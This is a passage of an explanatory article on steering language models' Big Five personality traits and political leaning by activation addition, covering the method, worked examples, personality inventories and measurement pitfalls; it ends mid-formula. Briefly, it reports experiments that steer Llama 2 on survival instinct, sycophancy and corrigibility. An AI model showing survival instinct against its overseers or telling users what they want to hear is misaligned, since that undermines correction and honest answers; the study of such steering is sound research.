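# Steering the Big Five personality traits and political leaning of language models by activation addition

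## Activation addition, the Big Five and political leaning

Activation addition changes how a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. It doesn't change the model's parameters or the prompt. Early experiments made a model angrier or made it bring up weddings. Researchers have since tried to change models' personality and political leaning in the same way. For personality, they often use the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe people (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For politics, they use a left-right scale, sometimes with a second scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

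### What a model computes

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model is a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 used in the first experiments, has 48. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so one can think of it as a point, or an arrow, in a space of 1,600 dimensions.

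*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of how the updates work. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, does its own computation and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer, also copy information from one token's stream to another's, so an early word can affect a much later one.

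This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 10, layer 11 receives it combined with the output of the earlier layers, with no separate signal to identify it as an addition.

### The 2023 algorithm

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, built their vectors from two short opposed prompts, for example "Love" and "Hate". The procedure has four steps:

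1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the negative prompt from those for the positive one. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the steering vector multiplied by a number α, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

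If h is the activation for the user's prompt, and h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two opposed prompts, the new activation is

h′ = h + α(h₊ − h₋)

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Turner and colleagues, who call α the injection coefficient, mostly used absolute values between 3 and 15. They found both α and the layer by trying combinations.

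In a toy example, a model's activations hold only two numbers. At the chosen layer, the opposed prompts "I love meeting people" and "I avoid meeting people" give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). The user's prompt, "On Saturday I am going to the", gives the activation (0.5, 2). Only two words can follow it, "party" and "library", and the rest of the model just uses the first number as the score for "party" and the second as the score for "library". The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities then gives "party" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first number minus the second.

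| α | New activation | Probability of "party" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1.5, 3) | 0.01 |
| 0 (no steering) | (0.5, 2) | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (2.5, 1) | 0.82 |
| 2 | (4.5, 0) | 0.99 |

Here d equals −1.5 + 3α. Each extra unit of α adds 3 to d, but the probability changes quickly in the middle of its range and hardly at all near 0 or 1. In a real model, dozens of non-linear layers follow the addition, and a large α can push the activations outside the range they had in training. When Turner and colleagues multiplied one of their wedding vectors by 100, GPT-2-XL produced broken sentences.

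The subtraction matters because it largely cancels features the two prompts share that are unrelated to the target, such as grammar and length. In one example, adding "Love" without subtracting anything failed, and the model kept insulting the person it was addressing.

Their main test used the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and a vector made from the prompt "weddings" minus an empty prompt, with α = 1. They generated 200 continuations for each layer where they added the vector. About 2% of unsteered continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with more than 90% when they added the vector at layer 6. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector cut perplexity on wedding-related sentences to 0.875 of its normal value and barely changed it on unrelated sentences (0.994). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence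 instead lowered perplexity about as much on the related sentences (0.890) but raised it on the unrelated ones (1.132).

Other results were mixed. When OPT, an open model from Meta, was used to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, steering raised its success score from 0.175 to 0.432 but also raised its disfluency score from 8.95 to 24.2. A vector meant to make GPT-2-XL write a particular cry after the word "goose" produced nonsense. These models are old and weak, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

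### From one pair to many

A vector from a single pair carries the accidents of that pair. "I love meeting people" differs from "I avoid meeting people" in sociability, but also in warmth of tone and in the word "love". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of contrast pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question that ended either with the letter of the answer showing the behaviour or with the letter of the opposite answer. With N pairs, the vector is

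v = (1/N) Σ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

which is the same as the average activation on the positive texts minus the average on the negative ones, hence the name mean-difference vector. Peculiarities that vary from question to question tend to average out, and what all the pairs have in common remains. The team then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, where Turner and colleagues had usually added theirs at the start of the prompt.

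On Llama 2 13B Chat, they measured the average probability the model gave to the answer that matched a behaviour. For questions about survival instinct, it rose from 0.35 to 0.63 with the vector added (α = 1) and fell to 0.28 with it subtracted (α = −1). For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. So a vector built carefully from many pairs can still fail to push the model in the intended direction. Averaging remains a standard way to derive a trait vector, but there are others, such as training a linear classifier on the activations.

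### Concepts as directions

In most computer programs, adding numbers to a roughly chosen region of memory would produce garbage. Turner and colleagues use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why language models still produce coherent text when their activations are changed this way. The hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If extraversion had such a direction, adding a positive multiple of it would increase extraversion.

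There is a theoretical case for expecting this. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified mathematical model of text to argue that next-token prediction, together with the way the training algorithm settles on a solution, pushes concepts towards linear form. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of concepts a model can store and read out linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. But when there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so pushing the activation along one generally moves it a little along others.

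Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version, since several models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts. They also want researchers to separate two claims that are often confused, that a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression) can read a feature from the activations and that the model uses that information to produce its output. A probe can establish only the first claim, while steering provides evidence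 about the second.

How well a linear probe works can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their colour. A search for an extraversion direction runs the same risk of using the wrong feature, because psychologists developed the concept to describe people and a model may divide up behaviour differently.

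The proofs, including that of Jiang and colleagues, concern a model's last layer, but steering tends to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and practice as an open problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examines why steering can fail, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering worked more reliably where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and where the positive and negative activations lay well apart along the steering vector. Anyone steering a trait can check both properties before generating any text. Braun interprets the results to mean that steering becomes unreliable when no single straight direction approximates the behaviour well.

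### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Activation addition changes a model's internal activations as it processes text. It leaves the input text unchanged, which prompting does not, and needs no further training to change the model's parameters, as fine-tuning does. A user can therefore set its strength to any value and remove it at once.

Combining steering with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can work better than using either alone. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 13B Chat. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, a system prompt raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79, steering raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. For a preference for immediate rewards, the score was 0.81 with the system prompt, 0.66 with steering, and 0.94 with both. They tried only a few prompts, so it is unclear from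 these results which method is stronger. The difference in computing time between steering and fine-tuning is clearer. Fine-tuning the smaller 7B model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while building a steering vector took less than five minutes on one.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of why prompting and steering add up. They treat a model's behaviour as if it reflected a probability that some concept c, such as a narcissistic persona, applies to the conversation x. By Bayes' rule,

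log odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + log likelihood ratio of x

Examples in the prompt supply evidence and so increase the last term. Steering shifts the prior odds by an amount that depends on its strength. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, steered it at various strengths, and asked whether it would say given statements. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out data. As in the toy table, equal steps in steering strength do not produce equal changes in behaviour. A vector that barely changes the answers after one prompt may flip them after another that has already brought the model close to the turning point.

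Unlike prompting, activation addition requires the ability to read and alter a model's activations while it runs. A customer who can only exchange text with a company's server cannot do this, so the published experiments use models whose parameters anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### The Big Five

The Big Five are based on the idea that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter in daily life. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an English dictionary and listed nearly 18,000 words for describing a person. Later researchers shortened such lists, asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on each word, and looked at which ratings were correlated. People rated highly on "talkative" tend to be rated highly on "sociable" and "energetic" too, but their ratings on "tidy" are much harder to predict.

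Factor analysis reduces such correlations to a small number of dimensions. It models each rating as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus noise, with weights chosen to reproduce the correlations in the data. Study after study found the same five factors. Psychologists named them afterwards, based on the words with the largest weights.

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Low scorers tend to be |
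|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to art and ideas | practical, conventional, fond of the familiar |
| Conscientiousness | organised, dependable, persistent | careless, impulsive, easily distracted |
| Extraversion | sociable, talkative, assertive | quiet, reserved, content alone |
| Agreeableness | trusting, cooperative, sympathetic | critical, competitive, suspicious |
| Neuroticism | anxious, moody, easily upset | calm, even-tempered, hard to rattle |

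People have each trait to varying degrees, and most fall somewhere in the middle. Traits are measured with an inventory, a questionnaire of short statements, and a trait score is the average of the answers to several varied statements. An inventory might measure extraversion with "I start conversations", "I take charge" and "I keep in the background", each answered from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The last statement is scored in reverse, so a 2 becomes a 4. Someone who answers 4, 5 and 2 scores (4 + 5 + 4)/3, or about 4.3. Because the score is an average, a person who chats with everyone but never takes charge can get the same score as someone who is moderately sociable and moderately assertive. Similarly, a steering vector may make a model chattier and raise its extraversion score without changing its assertiveness.

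### The political axes

Political leaning is where a set of answers falls on one or two scales. On the economic left-right axis, the left favours redistribution, public services and regulation of business, and the right favours markets, private ownership and low taxes. The libertarian-authoritarian axis concerns how far the state should control personal conduct and enforce order, in matters such as drugs, censorship and policing. The axes are logically independent, so a person can want both a large welfare state and harsh policing, or neither. Published political tests may use one axis or both.

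American writers often use a single scale from liberal to conservative, which combines economic and social questions. Lee and colleagues list liberal versus conservative perspective among the features that researchers have found to be linear in language models, most clearly in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A direction found using this scale need not match either the economic or the social axis. A political position, like a trait score, is also an average, so a model that answers far to the left on taxes and far to the right on trade unions can get the same central score as one that gives moderate answers to everything.

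## Measuring a language model's personality

Showing that steering has made a model more extraverted requires measuring its extraversion before and after. Researchers score models' answers to personality inventories, their responses to described situations and the style of their free text, and some now read traits from the activations. These measures often give different results for the same model. Researchers also dispute whether inventory scores, which are the easiest to collect, reflect anything like a trait in a language model.

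### Inventories

Most studies use one of a few personality inventories written for people. The IPIP-NEO is free to use and has 300 statements, 60 for each Big Five trait. The IPIP-NEO-120 is shorter and measures the traits about as well. The Big Five Inventory has only 44 items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The Machine Personality Inventory, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), puts such statements in the second person. Its 120-item form, MPI-120, is the direct equivalent of the IPIP-NEO-120. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found errors in the longer form, where the garbled item "Areuse your friends" appears three times.

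A researcher can let the model write its answer, or can take whichever of "1", "2" and so on the model assigns the highest probability. Each item can have its own conversation, or all the items can share a single conversation. If they share one, earlier answers become part of the model's input and can influence later ones.

An inventory measures how a model describes itself when it has to choose from fixed options. The test takes little time, and researchers can compare the model's scores with those of thousands of people. But some items, such as "I like to go to parties", make sense only for someone with a body and a social life.

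The invented inventory below measures agreeableness with four statements. Two models rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The score for a forward-keyed statement is the rating itself, and the score for a reverse-keyed statement is 6 minus the rating.

| Statement | Keying | Model A: answer → points | Model B: answer → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I go out of my way to help people | forward | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 |
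| I assume that others mean well | forward | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 |
| I would rather win an argument than settle it | reverse | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 |
| I lose patience with people who complain | reverse | 1 → 5 | 4 → 2 |
| Trait score (average points) | | 4.5 | 3.5 |

On the two forward-keyed statements alone, both models would score 4.5. The reverse-keyed ones separate them, because model B also tends to agree with statements that describe a disagreeable person. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, call this a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. They estimate it alongside the trait. If F is the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items, R is the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items and 3 is the midpoint of the scale, then

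trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Model A has F = 4.5 and R = 1.5, which gives a trait score of 4.5 and no bias. Model B has F = 4.5 and R = 3.5, which gives a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 1.

### Situations, free text and essays

A situational judgment test describes a scene and asks what the respondent would do. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced TRAIT, the best-known such test for language models, which has about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. These were made by turning items from the Big Five Inventory and a short questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy into concrete situations, with the help of a database of everyday events. The paper reports that TRAIT is more reliable and valid than earlier personality tests for models, and that models refuse to answer it less often. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026)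 prefers TRAIT to human questionnaires, arguing that models have no persistent personality to describe in a self-report.

Multiple choice still restricts a model to answers someone else wrote. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) therefore had models respond to TRAIT situations in their own words, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5. For each MPI-120 item, Blas and colleagues picked the 25 everyday events closest to it in meaning, had GPT-5.1 write a new situation around each event, and removed near-duplicates. The tested model then completed a reply of up to 64 tokens that began "I would".

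A judge model can score any other text in the same way. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) asked a model open questions, such as how it would spend a free evening, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Such scores are closer to what a user would notice than self-ratings are, but they depend on how the judge model interprets the trait. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with five of the researchers, who each looked at 200 pairs of texts and ranked the steering methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did. The five agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The texts expressed emotions such as anger and joy, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that a judge model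 can score Big Five traits.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used a classifier, which requires neither a questionnaire nor a judge. They trained it to infer writers' traits from embeddings of human-written essays. It responds more to how a text is written than to what its author would do. The team also lists as a weakness that it may misread chatbot replies, which differ from the essays in form and subject. Steering can change the score on one of these measures and leave another almost unchanged, so whether an experiment appears to succeed can depend on the measure used.

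### The case for inventory scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, applied the standards psychologists use for human tests to 18 models. Computing correlations requires many respondents, and a single model is only one, so the team simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. Each respondent took the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 related tests. Each item had its own prompt, so the order of the items could not affect the answers.

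They checked the scores for reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity. Reliability means that items for the same trait correlate with each other. Convergent validity means that scores for the same trait correlate across two inventories, such as extraversion on one with extraversion on the other. Discriminant validity means that this correlation is clearly higher than the correlations between different traits, and they required an average gap of at least 0.40.

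| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Average gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B (instruction-tuned) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B (instruction-tuned) | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (instruction-tuned) | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o (instruction-tuned) | 0.90 | 0.48 |

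Base models, which are trained only to continue text, failed. Models further trained to follow instructions did much better, and the larger ones did best. The scores also correlated with other tests as they do in people. Among the larger models, for example, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression. However, the aggression test was also a questionnaire, so this could reflect a model's knowledge of how agreeable people answer questionnaires. When the team added trait adjectives to the prompt at nine levels of intensity, the IPIP-NEO scores closely followed the requested level in 11 of 12 models (average rank correlations of at least 0.80).

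*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also describes models' profiles as coherent and relatively stable, more so for personality traits than for psychiatric symptoms. It does not test behaviour and leaves open whether the scores are valid for language models.

### Wording, order and response bias

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2026), gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory and other questionnaires to 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They used 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question, and collected more than two million responses. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Having a model reason before it answered usually made its answers more variable. Rewriting the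 items to suit a language model, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not reduce the variability.

Not all of this variability affects a trait score. The team measured variation in individual questions, but a trait score averages eight or more. If nine questions varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Asking each question in a new conversation also removes the order effect. Paraphrasing is harder to avoid, and in models above 50 billion parameters it increased variability more than reordering did. Earlier results conflict. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 was nearly as consistent as people, while *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found large changes both when the test was repeated and when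 its items were reworded.

Meyer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model's answers may not reflect a trait. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, each in its default state, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If a trait drives the answers, agreement with the forward-keyed items should correlate negatively with agreement with the reverse-keyed ones across respondents. Depending on the trait, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Models that agreed with "I worry about things" also tended to agree with "I keep my cool", and five of the 56 gave the same number for every item.

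If ρ is this correlation, response bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, this share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people.

Response bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk tests, models' answers appeared more consistent on tests with fewer reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with almost no reverse-keyed items, which psychologists would normally consider good, but around zero or below on balanced tests. The pattern persisted when the researchers flipped the order of the answer options, showed or hid earlier items, and read the answers from probabilities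 instead of text. The ten proprietary models had about half the bias of the open ones on average (0.23 against 0.48), but more than the average person (0.09). Steering experiments mostly use small open models, where this bias is worse.

Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier reliability figures, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. But Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers under 1,250 prompts. For Flan-PaLM 62B, reliability on the IPIP-NEO averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. A response bias can't easily explain that result, because the test has nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered its reliability. Steering also changes a single model, which makes it more like the second comparison. Its results still need a check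 for bias, since a steering vector could simply make a model agree more with everything. F and R would then both rise, and a test made up mostly of forward-keyed items would show the trait increasing.

### Desirable answers and actual behaviour

Balanced keying doesn't remove socially desirable answering. A model that presents itself well agrees that it is helpful and disagrees that it is rude, which are the same answers a highly agreeable model would give. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned ones described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Tosato and colleagues found that the largest models scored more favourably than people usually do. An inventory alone cannot show whether such a model has learned to act kindly or only to describe itself as kind.

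Han and colleagues tested whether models' questionnaire scores predict their behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire on self-regulation and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones. Others measured stereotyped associations, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the human direction.

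A prompt asking for an agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001) but had almost no effect on giving in to the user (0.03, p = 0.67). This is good evidence that a model's self-description can change without the behaviour that accompanies that description in people. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't agreeable, since a kind person can still keep their view of a moral dilemma.

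Some links between traits and behavior do hold. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with three models in which agreeableness was the main trait promoting cooperation and the other traits mattered little. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the personality they asked for also affected the social media posts a model wrote. Cooperation and the tone of a post are closer to what the trait words mean than card games and confidence ratings are, which may explain part of the difference in results.

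A model's self-description can also stop matching its text during a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a strongly marked persona rated themselves nearly the same at the 18th turn as at the 6th, but observers rated the persona as weaker in the later text. A questionnaire at the end of a long conversation would not have shown this change.

### Reading a trait from activations

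Ma and colleagues proposed a measure that depends less on the wording of questions, which they call Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). It places a model's ordinary state on a line between two extremes. For extraversion, the model answers a set of open questions three times: under instructions to be outgoing, under instructions to be withdrawn, and under neutral instructions. The researchers average its activations at one layer over each set of responses, which gives h₊, h₋ and h₀. A judge model scores the outgoing and the withdrawn answers from 0 to 100, with averages s₊ and s₋. The neutral answers get no score from the judge. Their position comes from the activations:

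v = h₊ − h₋

c = (h₀ − h₋)·v / (v·v)

score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

The dot stands for the dot product (multiply matching numbers and add up the results). The vector v is a mean-difference vector, and c is the neutral state's position on a scale from the withdrawn extreme (0) to the outgoing extreme (1). The method limits c to values between 0 and 1.

Suppose again that activations hold only two numbers, with h₊ = (3, 1), h₋ = (1, 2) and h₀ = (2, 2). Then v = (2, −1), h₀ − h₋ = (1, 0) and c = 2/5 = 0.4. If the judge gives the outgoing answers 90 and the withdrawn ones 10, the model's extraversion score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. The point (2, 2) isn't on the line between the extremes, where the closest point is (1.8, 1.6), and the score doesn't reflect the gap between these two points. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the score if a trait follows a curve in activation space.

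They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with ten versions of each test. They reworded the items in the inventories, and for judged text and PVNI they replaced the open questions with others about the same trait. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every model and trait. The results for extraversion, on a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Model | IPIP-NEO-120 | Judged free text | PVNI |
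|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.8 ± 14.9 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

The most extraverted model is Llama on the inventory, Qwen in judged text and Mistral on PVNI. A method that returned 50 for every model would have a standard deviation of zero, so stability alone cannot show which ranking is right. Ma and colleagues claim only that PVNI varies less, and they did not test whether its scores predict behaviour better.

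PVNI becomes circular when the same vector both steers the model and measures it. Adding αv to the neutral activation changes the coefficient to

(h₀ + αv − h₋)·v / (v·v) = c + α

In the example, steering with α = 0.5 raises c from 0.4 to 0.9 and the score from 42 to 82. This increase comes directly from adding the vector, and would happen even if the model went on to write exactly the same words. Measuring at a later layer has the same problem, because the added vector stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it. A safer procedure is to give the steered model's text to an unsteered copy and measure the copy's activations, which depend only on the words. But if the vector captured something other than extraversion, such as the use of exclamation marks, steering would add exclamation marks and the measurement would still count them as extraversion.

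Text classifiers carry a similar risk. Blas and colleagues trained theirs on the same statements they had used to derive their steering vectors. They describe these classifiers as biased and used them only to search for a good steering strength. They had GPT-5.1 score the final comparison.

### The baseline

A steering experiment first needs the unsteered model's scores on all five traits, measured with the same system prompt, sampling settings and answer format as the steered model's. One run isn't enough; Han and colleagues collected 27 answers to each item, using three system prompts, three sampling temperatures and three repetitions. Also varying the wording of the items and the order of the answer options shows how much a score changes without steering. Qwen's extraversion score on the IPIP-NEO-120 had a standard deviation of 12.8 points across wordings, so a rise of 10 points could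 come from a change of wording alone. Using the same set of wordings before and after steering makes the comparison much more precise.

The baseline should record the averages of each trait's forward- and reverse-keyed items separately, so that a later rise in both reveals a response bias. It should also include the full text of the model's open-ended answers to situations, so that one judge can score steered and unsteered texts together without knowing which is which. The fluency of the unsteered answers should be recorded too. Blas and colleagues, for example, stopped increasing the steering strength once average fluency fell below 95% of the unsteered level.

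The baseline also shows how far steering can raise or lower a trait's score. Ma and colleagues' three models scored between 75 and 98 out of 100 for agreeableness on every instrument. A vector that makes such a model more agreeable can add only a few points, so a small rise may be weak evidence of how well the vector works. Steering the same model towards low agreeableness is a much clearer test.

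## Building a steering vector for a trait

To build a steering vector for a trait, a researcher chooses texts that show the trait and texts that show its opposite, records the model's activations at chosen tokens in both, and derives a direction from the two sets of activations. The main ways to derive the direction are to subtract one set's average from the other's or to train a linear probe to tell the sets apart. Most of the debate has been about this last step, but the results so far suggest that the choice of texts and tokens matters at least as much.

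### Choosing the texts

The simplest material is short first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness. For each trait, Blas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play a person with the trait and a person without it, and write 35,000 texts in each role. Each text began with "I" and had at most 48 tokens. They kept 500 texts per role that were fluent and not too similar to one another. These statements can cover many sides of a trait, but they show how an agreeable person describes themselves, which may differ from how that person answers someone else's question.

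One way to build a steering vector is to instruct the model to act out the trait. Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, wrote system prompts for 179 traits ("You are deeply introverted") and ran Llama 3 8B on 1,500 everyday prompts with and without these system prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses the persona vectors method, which takes five instructions that bring out the trait, five that bring out its opposite, and 20 questions.

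Allbert and colleagues subtracted the activations for neutral prompts, whereas the persona-vector recipe subtracts those for the opposite trait. An instruction to be introverted or extraverted requires the model to play a part, and a neutral prompt doesn't. A vector for trait minus neutral may therefore include whatever role-play adds to the activations, while subtracting the opposite trait should cancel most of it. Instructions can also produce caricatures. In one of Allbert and colleagues' examples, a "shy" answer to a question about business strategy is full of stammering and repetitions of "you know". A vector built from such answers could add the stammer along with the shyness.

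Dialogues show a trait in exchanges with other people. BIG5-CHAT is a large set of dialogues modelled on how people with different traits write. It was made for training models, but its high- and low-trait replies could also serve as contrast pairs. Handa, Wu and colleagues built a balanced set of high- and low-trait responses for making steering vectors in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*.

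All these sources sort texts into two groups. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) instead gives each text numerical scores. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. On the item about feeling little concern for others, the model disagreed as Tony Soprano and strongly agreed as Logan Roy. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations became a description of the character. The researchers then put each description in the system prompt, asked ten general questions and recorded the activations. No person rated the characters, so the scores reflect how the model represents them. This is a weakness for measuring personality, but less of one for finding how the model represents extraversion.

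A steering vector may not need many texts. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions, vectors built from 100 texts per class worked well. The words around the texts made a large difference. Their best template began each text with a sentence telling the model to pretend to feel the emotion. Without that sentence, the share of open-ended answers showing the right emotion fell from 73% to 46%, and the model's accuracy at picking its emotion from a list fell from 99% to 6%.

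### Where to read the activations

A text of 20 tokens produces 20 activations at every layer, but most methods need only one. A researcher can take the last token's activation, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens but also reflects what the model is about to write. Averaging over all the tokens reduces the effect of any single word. The average can also cover only the model's reply.

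Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the position and the method independently. The table gives their results for emotion vectors built from Reddit comments and added at layers 16 and 17 with the same strength.

| Method | Tokens read | Right emotion in open-ended answers | Right emotion picked from a list | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | all | 72.5% | 98.6% | 3.2 |
| Linear probe | all | 73.2% | 98.6% | 3.2 |
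| Mean difference | last | 59.8% | 55.7% | 2.4 |
| Linear probe | last | 58.0% | 51.4% | 2.5 |

All the results depend on the choice of tokens, but hardly at all on the method. Averaging over tokens isn't always better, though. With neutral sentences paired with emotional versions of them, vectors from the last token did better than averaged ones (57% against 47% in open-ended answers, and 64% against 0% on the list).

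For personality, Frising and Balcells compared vectors taken from three positions. They steered the model on extraversion and had it pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With vectors averaged over the prompt, the choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased. Vectors averaged over the reply gave more gradual but less reliable changes, and vectors from the last prompt token didn't steer reliably.

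### Three ways to derive a direction

The mean-difference vector is μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation on the trait texts minus the average on the opposite ones. Blas and colleagues divide it by two, so that a strength of 1 shifts an activation by the distance from the midpoint of the two averages to either average.

A logistic probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that an activation h came from a text showing the trait:

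p(h) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

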